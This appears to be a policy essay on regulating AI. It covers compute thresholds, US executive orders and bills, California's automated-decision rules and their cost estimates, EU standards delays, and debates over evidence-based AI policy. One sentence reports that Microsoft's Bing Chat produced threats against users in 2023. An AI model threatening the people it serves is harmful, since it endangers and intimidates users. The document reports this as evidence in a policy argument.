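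Computation used after training is harder to regulate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that both laws ignore the computation a model uses when it answers. A capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. Ansari examined 20 ways to govern models in use and found that 15 already have commercial technology behind them, though none would stop a determined state from evading it. The law is less developed than the technology, and because monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that counting a company's chips doesn't, an official would need a clear power to require it.

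### Validity against certainty

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year to cover a set percentile of newly released models, and a risk index that combines several measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer from the AI developer where Hooker then worked, turned the critique into options for policymakers. A moving threshold would keep up with the field better than a fixed one. But a company starting a training run couldn't be sure whether the duty would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors released later in the year.

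Heim and Koessler suggest that a crude measure of risk can justify a duty that costs little and that a regulator can later lift, such as sending a notice. They suggest basing expensive or permanent duties on something more closely tied to the risk, such as tests of what the model can do. This seems the most useful advice in the dispute for someone drafting a rule, because they can follow it before the science is settled.

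A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can cross the threshold too. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁵ training run at about $7 million in 2024. They have the computation a dollar buys doubling roughly every two years, so the same run would cost about $3 million by late 2026. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill that used a 10²⁵ threshold and that he attributed to Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. More efficient training has the opposite effect, because it lets developers reach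 a given capability while staying below the threshold.

The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. A study for the Commission in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposed regular reviews for this purpose. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

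CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, makes a deeper objection, that the thresholds depart from the technology-neutral approach of the rest of the act. The credit law in Booth's example has lasted half a century partly because it regulates a lender's decision rather than the technology used to make it. That approach works less well when the aim is to examine a model before anyone has used it to make a decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric as well as the number.

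### The weakness of borrowed authority

President Trump revoked the 2023 order because he disagreed with it, and he didn't need Congress to do so. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and he later used it to increase mineral production, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration’s Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production* describes. A measure that relies on a president's general power lasts only as long as presidents want to use the power that way. It can also fail in court. After *Loper Bright*, a judge wouldn't have had to accept the Commerce Department's view that a survey of the defence industry could include regular reports on AI models.

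By late 2026 the federal government had moved away from counting operations. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

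This trigger tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does, because it tests what a model can do, but it gives companies much less certainty. A developer can't calculate its model's score before training, and because the benchmark is classified, it may have to ask the government whether the model qualifies.

The order cites the Constitution and the laws of the United States but no particular statute. That is enough for a voluntary scheme, because a government needs no special power to make a request. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. In practice, the scheme seems to have become less voluntary. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system and noting that the administration hadn't published the framework or made clear which models it covers. *Uncovering the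 Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for information about it. Without the framework's text, a company that wants to refuse can't easily tell what power, if any, the government could use against it.

Compute thresholds remain in American state law. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and California's uses the same 10²⁶ figure as the revoked order. Three bills in Congress would give the federal government firmer legal authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of the three, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, in effect writing the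 administration's current practice into law.

A statute would be harder for the next president to discard than an executive order, but it would also take effect more slowly. Under the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three bills, the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. The 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the order's reporting duty.

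## Working out what a rule costs and whether it can be enforced

A rule can have a solid legal basis and still fail because it costs too much or because nobody can catch the companies that break it. Officials usually have to estimate a rule's cost before they adopt it. The requirements for checking whether it can be enforced are less strict, so enforcement problems often appear later.

### What officials have to calculate

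US agencies write a regulatory impact analysis for each economically significant rule. They describe what would happen without the rule, then estimate the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives. The analysis of bills in Congress is narrower. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimates how nearly every bill that a full committee approves would change federal spending and revenue. It also identifies large costs for companies and state governments but doesn't judge whether the benefits are worth the money. British departments write impact assessments for significant regulations, and the independent Regulatory Policy Committee reviews the larger ones. The European Commission's assessments cover economic, social and environmental effects.

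Economists can do most of this work, but for an AI rule they need technical people to tell them how many models a legal definition covers, how long a competent test takes and how much computing it uses. They also need to know how much testing companies already do, because only the extra testing counts as a cost of the rule. The hardest input to provide is an estimate of how much the rule would reduce the chance of harm, and without it nobody can quantify the benefits.

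The arithmetic itself can be simple. Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that a bill requires a government office to test every new frontier model. Eight developers each release four models a year, and each model takes six staff-weeks to test:

8 × 4 × 6 = 192 staff-weeks a year

If a tester works 46 weeks a year after holidays and training, the office needs about four full-time testers (192 ÷ 46 ≈ 4.2), a figure a budget analyst can use. Management and computing are additional costs.

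The number of testers needed depends heavily on details that a lawyer or an economist could easily miss. If "release" includes monthly updates to existing models, the total rises to 576 staff-weeks and the office needs 12 or 13 testers. An annual average also doesn't account for busy periods. If the office had 30 days with each model, as in the current voluntary US scheme, and five developers released models in the same month, it would need seven testers to do 30 staff-weeks of testing in a little over four weeks. Someone who has run such tests could say in a short email whether six staff-weeks per model is realistic and which updates need a new test.

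### How California's privacy agency cut its rules

A cost estimate helped shrink an AI rule in California in 2025. The state's privacy agency had drafted rules on automated decision-making technology, meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps someone make them. The package also required cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. The agency had to produce a full economic assessment because state law requires one for any rule with an impact above $50 million.

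The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) first estimated that the package would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year after that. Business groups thought this estimate was too low. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), from the state's chamber of commerce, publicised a rival analysis in which job and revenue losses were at least twice the agency's figure.

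In April 2025 the agency's board debated whether to abandon the automated-decision rules, according to Perkins Coie's *CPPA Signals Significant Revisions Ahead*. It decided to keep them but told staff to narrow them. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the resulting draft as "cut to the bone". The earlier draft had included software that merely helped a person decide. According to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025), the new one covered only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and only for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Staff also removed behavioural advertising and all mention of artificial intelligence.

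LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reported the new first-year cost of the automated-decision rules, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) gave the ten-year figures for the whole package.

| Estimate | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated-decision rules, first-year cost | $834 million | $143 million |
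| Whole package, first-year cost | $3.5 billion | about $1.25 billion |
| Whole package, ten-year cost | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Share of businesses under the automated-decision rules | 25%, 50% or 100% (three scenarios) | 10% (5,233 firms) |
| Whole package, ten-year benefits | $186 billion | $282 billion |

The agency finished the rules in September 2025, according to *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

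The board faced other pressures besides cost. Governor Gavin Newsom and business groups argued that the agency was exceeding its authority, and LAist reported that two leaders seen as pro-consumer had recently left. But board members had asked for savings. In the transcript of the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Meeting* (2025) on 1 May, one member, Mr. Worthe, thanked staff for reducing both the cost and the number of businesses covered, because "that was the point we asked for".

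The estimates were less reliable than their precision suggests. The agency based the 10% share on its "knowledge and expertise", without citing a survey of how businesses use such software. LAist's report that 90% of businesses would no longer have to comply is true only if all of them had been covered before. If the 25% scenario was right, the number that had to comply fell by 60%. Some of the savings on audits came from a new assumption, not from a change in what businesses had to do. The agency decided that every business should already be following a security framework under existing law, so it cut its estimate of audit hours by 30% for all of them. When Worthe asked whether staff couldn't model the wider economic effects because the board had given them about two days, a staff member replied, "Yeah, essentially." CalChamber (2025) later called the economic analysis "paper-thin".

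Even more oddly, the California Privacy Protection Agency's estimate of the benefits rose by almost $100 billion after the agency weakened the rules. The agency attributed the increase to reductions in cybercrime that keep accumulating once the audits are fully in place. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* also lists a less strict alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than the rules it adopted. The most likely explanation is that the agency updated the figures for its own rules but not for the alternatives.

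The agency counted only the money that businesses would save from fewer cyberattacks, and it credited those savings to the audits and risk assessments. The automated-decision rules therefore had an estimated cost of $448 million over ten years and no benefit in dollars. The agency noted that consumers would gain transparency and control, but a board looking for savings could cut these rules without lowering the estimated total benefit. Researchers study how often hiring and lending software wrongly rejects people. If they had given the agency a defensible error rate, an economist could have estimated what those rejections cost. That estimate would have given the board a benefit to weigh against the cost of the rules, though it might not have changed the vote, given the other pressures.

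### From a duty to a penalty

The same form puts the agency's own expected extra costs at $44,625 once for web forms and $129,035 a year for handling complaints and filings. The yearly cost is about $2.50 for each of the 52,326 businesses. The agency pays for investigations from its wider budget, but its staff have warned that money for enforcement isn't guaranteed from year to year, according to National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*.

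A rule is enforceable if a body that exists and has the staff can detect, prove and penalise a breach. That takes five things, and the rule fails if any one of them is missing:

1. A duty. The law states who must do what.
2. A measurable criterion. Two competent inspectors looking at the same facts would agree on whether the company complied.
3. Evidence. Records or test results exist, and the inspector can get them.
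4. An inspector. Some body has the legal power, the skills and the time to look.
5. A penalty. Breaking the rule costs more than complying with it.

A law that tells developers to "ensure the model is safe" has no measurable criterion, because it doesn't specify which harms count, in which uses, or how often the model may fail. A developer could pass 20 tests and declare the model safe, while an inspector ran a different test and found a serious failure. Both could be acting in good faith, and a judge would have no basis for choosing between them, even if legislators added more inspectors or higher fines.

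Drafters have two common ways to fix a duty that is hard to enforce. One is to set a performance standard, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that a model may answer in a fixed test. An inspector can check this, but developers can train for the test, and researchers often can't say what the pass mark should be. The other is to require a process in which developers run certain tests, keep the records and hand them over on request. Much of California's frontier AI law takes this form. Process duties are easier to enforce, but a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

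California's privacy rules show how cutting costs can also remove evidence. Under the earlier draft, a company that used software for hiring could avoid offering applicants an opt-out if it had evaluated the software for errors and discrimination and had set up policies and training. The final rules require only that the software works for the company's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The company no longer needs an evaluation that an inspector could ask to see, so the inspector may have to test the software.

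The narrower definition causes a similar difficulty. A company falls outside the automated-decision rules if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Supporters of stronger rules fear that employers will claim their software is only advisory. An inspector can learn from a job description whether a recruiter had the authority to overrule the software, but not whether the recruiter really examined 400 rejections in an afternoon. Researchers could help by suggesting what to measure, such as the time reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

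Risk assessments rely heavily on the companies being regulated. Each year a business tells the agency how many assessments it carried out and what kinds of data they involved, and an executive attests under penalty of perjury that this is true. The agency sees a full report only if it asks for one, and no outsider has to take part. Brandie Nonnecke, a board member, worried that companies would be "writing the exam by which they're graded". Agency staff replied that the enforcement division could demand reports and bring cases. The agency would still have to judge whether an assessment was good enough, and Nonnecke pointed out that the field hadn't settled what an adequate one looks like.

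### Rules that assume missing methods

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, argued that this problem was widespread because rules often presuppose techniques that don't exist. They catalogued unsolved problems in assessing AI systems, giving outsiders access to them, and verifying what developers report. For example, a duty to label AI-generated text assumes the label will survive when somebody rewrites the text. An official could use the catalogue to identify duties that sound reasonable but might be unenforceable.

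Researchers have since built some of the missing tools, especially for recording and comparing test results. In February 2026, one group launched Every Eval Ever, a common format and shared store for the results of AI tests. Others have automated how descriptions are written for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these in a public tool that shows what each reported score measures, who reported it and what information is missing.

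They then used the tool to audit about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the scores, the public record lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. The usual omissions were the maximum length of the model's answers and the temperature, which controls how random they are. Tests of AI agents need more settings, such as the agent's plan and the limits on what it may do, and those two were missing every time. The audit also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside tester both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outside testers reported 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers reported none.

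For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so nobody could compare it with anyone else's. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. This is a serious weakness in an enforcement case, because a company facing a fine over a bad score could defend itself by pointing to a better one from another laboratory.

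The only reporter was often an outsider, so the 98.2% figure doesn't measure how often companies grade themselves. Developers were the sole source far more often for tests of agents (15.1%) than for safety tests (0.8%). The audit also covers only published results. A regulator with the power to demand records could ask a developer for the missing settings, but only if it knew to ask and the developer had kept them.

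For the same study, the researchers interviewed 12 people, five of them in policy roles. All five stressed that officials need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together the technical details. All five also raised the question of who had reported a result. The interviewees who asked whether a benchmark's documentation was good enough to interpret a score at all were mostly people who used scores to make decisions. In response, the researchers gave the tool a plain-language view that describes what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Where the research view lists missing settings, the plain-language view explains that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

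One policy interviewee said the time saved was "huge", but five interviews can't show that officials make better decisions with the tool. The tool deliberately sets no pass mark, so it can help an official judge how far to trust a score but not decide what score to require.

### The EU's missing standards

The European Union adopted duties before the methods for checking compliance were ready. Among other things, the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Companies that fall short face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act leaves most of the detail about what counts as appropriate to technical standards.

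The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. A company doesn't have to follow a standard, but if it does, it can earn a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it has met the matching legal requirement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives this presumption only after the Commission has checked the finished text against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

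A timeline published by the Council of the EU shows that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final text of the Act appeared, and that they were due in April 2025. In 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were supposed to begin. Companies would therefore have had no time to apply the standards even if every one had met the new deadline. The timeline projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

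In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to publish standards sooner. If a draft did well in its public consultation, they could publish it without the formal vote and leave any comments from the consultation for the next version. Companies might therefore have to build their procedures around a text with known problems.

The EU then postponed the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have applied. The duties for stand-alone systems now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery begin on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have standards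 and guidelines before the duties began.

The standards bodies adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. An inspector can use it to check whether a procedure exists and whether staff follow it, but it doesn't specify how accurate a company's hiring software must be. A standard about procedures may have come first because people have written quality-management standards for decades, and writing another doesn't require solving a research problem.

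The same amending law also contains a duty that didn't have to wait, a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or material showing child sexual abuse. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the starting date as 2 December 2026, about four months after the law took effect. An inspector can often recognise a breach from the system's output, without a technical standard.

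Not everyone thinks missing standards are the Act's main problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers have only postponed the problem. If that's right, companies will face the same excessive demands in December 2027, with better instructions for meeting them. Standards can't settle whether the duties are worth their cost, but they would let officials estimate that cost properly. It's hard to work out what a company will spend on reaching an "appropriate" level of accuracy when nobody has defined the level.

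### Can a law force the methods to appear?

Some lawmakers would reply that the law should come before the methods. Few companies will pay for a test that no law requires, so without a law the test may never exist. California's agency made a similar argument in its cost form, where it expected its rules to encourage innovation and create demand for firms that specialise in audits, risk assessments and automated decisions.

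The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut some exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, though they didn't yet know how. The government later granted extensions, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. The law worked largely because inspectors could already measure exhaust emissions and so could tell whether carmakers had complied. For many duties a law might place on AI developers, there is no agreed way to measure success, so a developer that fails can plausibly claim to have complied.

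The European experience partly supports the argument. The standards bodies probably wouldn't have written EN 18286 without the Act, since the standard exists to help companies comply with the Act. But writing it took three years from the Commission's request, and the EU postponed the duties anyway. Companies that delayed preparing in the hope of an extension got one, so companies may take the next deadline less seriously.

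A law that forces people to develop new methods also gives power to whoever writes them. An elected parliament may debate a duty for years, then leave a technical committee that few voters have heard of to decide what it means in practice. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the EU's AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Nonnecke raises a similar concern about Californian companies setting the tests they must pass.

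California planned more carefully for a shortage of auditors. Alastair Mactaggart, a member of the privacy agency's board, warned that the cybersecurity rules would create a new industry of auditors and a scramble to hire them. The agency kept the audits but staggered the deadlines. Businesses with more than $100 million in revenue must complete their first audit by April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by April 2029, and smaller ones by April 2030. The largest companies will pay to train the first auditors, and the agency can amend the later dates if too few are available. Staggering the deadlines should work here because auditors already know how to check a company's security. It would work less well for a duty to make AI models safe, because more time and more auditors don't guarantee that anyone will discover how to test whether a model is safe.

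The reply is strongest where a law requires evidence that companies can already produce. A legislature could require developers to publish the temperature and the answer limit behind every benchmark score they advertise. This would cost very little, because developers need both settings to run the test, and an inspector could detect a breach by reading the announcement. It wouldn't make any model safer by itself, but after a few years researchers would have many scores they could reproduce and compare, which officials could use to decide what score a stricter law should require.

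## Caveats, expert disagreement and how much evidence is enough

Even a score that anyone can reproduce comes with caveats. The test may have covered only a few models, or people might use the system differently outside the laboratory. Honest researchers have to report these limits. But not acting is an official's default and needs no legal authority, budget or vote, so almost any stated doubt can become a reason to wait, however small the researcher thought it was.

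The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards after testing them and failing to rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An adviser could accurately tell a minister that developers can't show these models are safe, and recommend that the law require safeguards. The adviser could instead say, just as accurately, that no test has shown the models helping anyone build a weapon, and recommend waiting for better studies.

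A researcher can help an official by explaining how much a caveat matters to the decision. For example, "A larger study might halve this figure but is unlikely to bring it near zero" is more useful than "further research is needed".

### Three kinds of doubt

When officials hear that "the evidence is uncertain", the reason may be the limits of a study, disagreement among experts or a lack of company data. Waiting does little to resolve some of these problems.

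The safety report describes a typical limit of benchmark testing. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer and found that the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable versions. A regulator who had only the benchmark scores would have missed the problem. Other researchers can repeat such a study with more models or in real use, so waiting for more evidence makes sense if somebody is funding that work.

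Disagreement among experts is harder to resolve. Bommasani points out that some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others expect an important but normal technology. More tests of today's models may not settle this, because the experts disagree about the future and sometimes about how much weight to give an unlikely catastrophe. Officials also often can't tell how many experts hold each view. A hearing with one witness on each side looks like an even split, even if 95% of the field agrees with one of them.

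AI companies may already have some of the missing evidence. Developers know what they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how it did in internal tests, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. The safety report calls these gaps in outsiders' knowledge "information asymmetries" and lists them separately from gaps in scientific understanding. When an outside researcher writes that nobody knows how often a failure occurs in real use, the developer may have logs that would show it. Waiting won't make those logs public unless the company chooses to publish them or a law requires it to.

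### The evidence dilemma

Officials face what the safety report calls the evidence dilemma, because AI systems change faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that are hard to remove, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

According to the report, the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in the year before its second edition, whereas a major law typically takes years to pass. Researchers have robust data on harms from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities they rely on modelling, theory and controlled experiments. If officials demanded the same standard of proof for every risk, they would mostly act on harms that had already happened.

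The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, describes much the same problem. *AI explained*, a summary of the report by the UN information office UNRIC, adds that the world has more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, and that people rarely test whether they work. So officials often lack evidence about whether a policy would work, as well as about the risk it is meant to address.

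The dilemma is stated as if "acting" were one thing, but a government can act by banning a model or by asking its developer to fill in a form. Much of the dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is about how much proof each kind of action needs.

### The case for a high standard

In 2024, during the fight over a California AI safety bill, 17 researchers published a statement hosted by Stanford RegLab. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly on the grounds that it lacked an empirical basis. The researchers argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard "if policymakers pursue highly committal policy". They warned that a major law may do more harm than good if legislators pass it without clearly understanding the risk. In the meantime, they wanted governments and researchers to take steps such as making AI development more transparent and building tools to monitor harms after release.

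The argument has some force, because once a law takes effect, companies build their procedures around it and an agency hires staff to enforce it, which makes a mistake expensive to undo. The European Union, for example, committed to duties for high-risk AI systems before anyone knew how to check compliance, and then had to postpone them.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the 17, goes further in *AI Snake Oil*, a book he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. They call estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. If they are right, an official can't justify an expensive law by multiplying a huge harm by a small probability, because the probability has no sound basis.

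### Tobacco, fossil fuels and delay

The main reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), agrees that evidence is indispensable but argues that a high standard of proof can make evidence harder to get.

The existing evidence of AI's harms is biased. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers couldn't learn from it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. For example, a model trained not to insult a demographic group can still associate that group with worse traits in ways that are harder to spot. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

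The other reason is historical. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also found that five people who wrote the Stanford-hosted statement had company ties that it didn't disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies.

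The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was denying existing evidence. For some AI risks there is no such evidence yet, and people can point this out in good faith. The ozone layer, which the paper also mentions, is a better parallel because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look.

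The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

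A calculation with invented figures shows how this can be true. Suppose a licensing law would cost £200 million and would prevent £1 billion of harm if a certain risk is real. The law is worth its cost only if the chance that the risk is real is above 20% (200 ÷ 1,000). Officials put the chance at 10%, so they should reject it. Now suppose a reporting duty costing £5 million would reveal whether the risk is real before any harm occurs. If it is, the government can pass the licensing law after all and come out £800 million ahead. The expected gain from the reporting duty is

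0.10 × £800 million − £5 million = £75 million.

So a 10% chance is too low to justify the licence but high enough to justify the reports. This assumes that the reports are accurate and arrive in time. If companies file vague reports, or the harm comes first, the government has wasted £5 million.

### Fifteen ways to get evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, none of which depends on agreement about which AI risk matters most. They fall roughly into four types.

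| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institution (1) | A government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| Documentation (9) | Registration of frontier models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; outside risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; monitoring after release; security measures; use of computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Accountability (2) | Access to these documents for regulators and, in redacted form, the public; a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors |
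| Other sources of evidence (3) | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Documentation dominates the list because companies have a reason to avoid it. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a hazard can help the other side in court, so a company may prefer not to record dangers unless it has to. A voluntary report can also leave out whatever looks bad. If the law requires the record, and courts and regulators can read it, fixing the problem is the safer choice for the company.

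By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the goals and partly met five, while the UK met only one, by having an institute. That count is now old. According to the safety report, China, the EU and the United States have since begun to introduce measures such as safety disclosures and incident reporting, though it is too early to tell how useful they are.

Casper and colleagues expect the burden to be light, partly because the largest developers have already promised to do much of what would be required. This is more plausible for registration than for risk assessments. California's privacy agency expected the assessments and audits it required to cost businesses billions of dollars, although a rule for frontier developers would cover far fewer companies.

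Companies may also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is convincing if the reports are sound, but less so if a regulator misreads a tentative internal finding.

### Marginal risk

In July 2025 all 17 people who wrote the Stanford-hosted statement took a middle position, joined by three new co-authors. This time they disclosed their company ties. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to delay action, and they asked governments to help produce evidence faster. They wanted incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure by large developers, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith.

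Most of this overlaps with the 15 goals, so the two camps now disagree mainly about substantive laws. Even there they are fairly close, because Casper and colleagues accept that such laws need careful cost-benefit analysis.

The 20 researchers want evidence to be actionable as well as credible, meaning that it should help an official decide where to intervene. They recommend focusing on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing technology such as a search engine:

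marginal risk = risk with AI − risk without AI

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine and 14% do so with a search engine and an AI model. The model's marginal risk on this task is four percentage points. A study that tested only the group with the model would report 14% and make the model look more than three times as dangerous as it is. In this example, most of the risk would remain without the model. That strengthens the case for controls on companies that sell biological materials, because they would reduce the danger whether or not an attacker used AI.

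The concept of marginal risk can also serve as an argument for delay. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the baseline. According to the safety report, some companies judge a new model partly by how much risk it adds beyond models already on the market. If ten models in a row each add two percentage points of risk, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but the total risk rises by 20 points. An official should therefore ask for a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first of these models.

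### Who brings research to regulators

If companies want policy to rest on evidence, we might expect them to supply plenty of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 13,698 public comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. Removing mass mailings, duplicates and anything under two pages left 2,664 comments. They extracted the citations with a language model, then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

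| Commenter | All citations (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. The trade associations that often represent them cited more laws and government documents, but not reliably more research.

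Many of the cited findings were new. About 42% of the research citations in these comments were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed when the commenters cited them. An agency that refused to read preprints would miss that research. But 44% of the cited preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and others may follow.

Commenters also often cited their own organisation's work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made over half of these self-citations, and they included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. An official checking for one-sided evidence therefore needs to look at the particular organisation, not just whether it is a business.

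The study counts citations without examining how commenters used them, so a comment with 30 references could still misrepresent all of them. A "website" might be a blog post or a detailed technical report. The study also doesn't measure whether any citation changed a regulator's mind. The researchers suggest that industry's calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, since businesses cite so little, but a count of citations can't establish a motive. A company may be relying on unpublished operating experience, which would give regulators even more reason to ask for the underlying data.

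### Should NeurIPS organise a consensus?

None of this helps an official who has several credible papers with conflicting conclusions. Bommasani proposes that the NeurIPS conference organise scientific consensus on questions that matter for policy. Researchers already produce evidence, and the safety report brings it together, but when Bommasani wrote, there was no established process for working out what the field as a whole believes.

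The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by discussion rather than by vote. Where they can't agree, their reports use standard terms for degrees of likelihood and describe the competing views. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

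Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start with cheap trials: a standing working group, a track for papers that survey expert opinion or explain conflicting results, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference. One possible subject is model evaluation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use evaluation methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed which methods qualify. A consensus would help the European Commission enforce this requirement.

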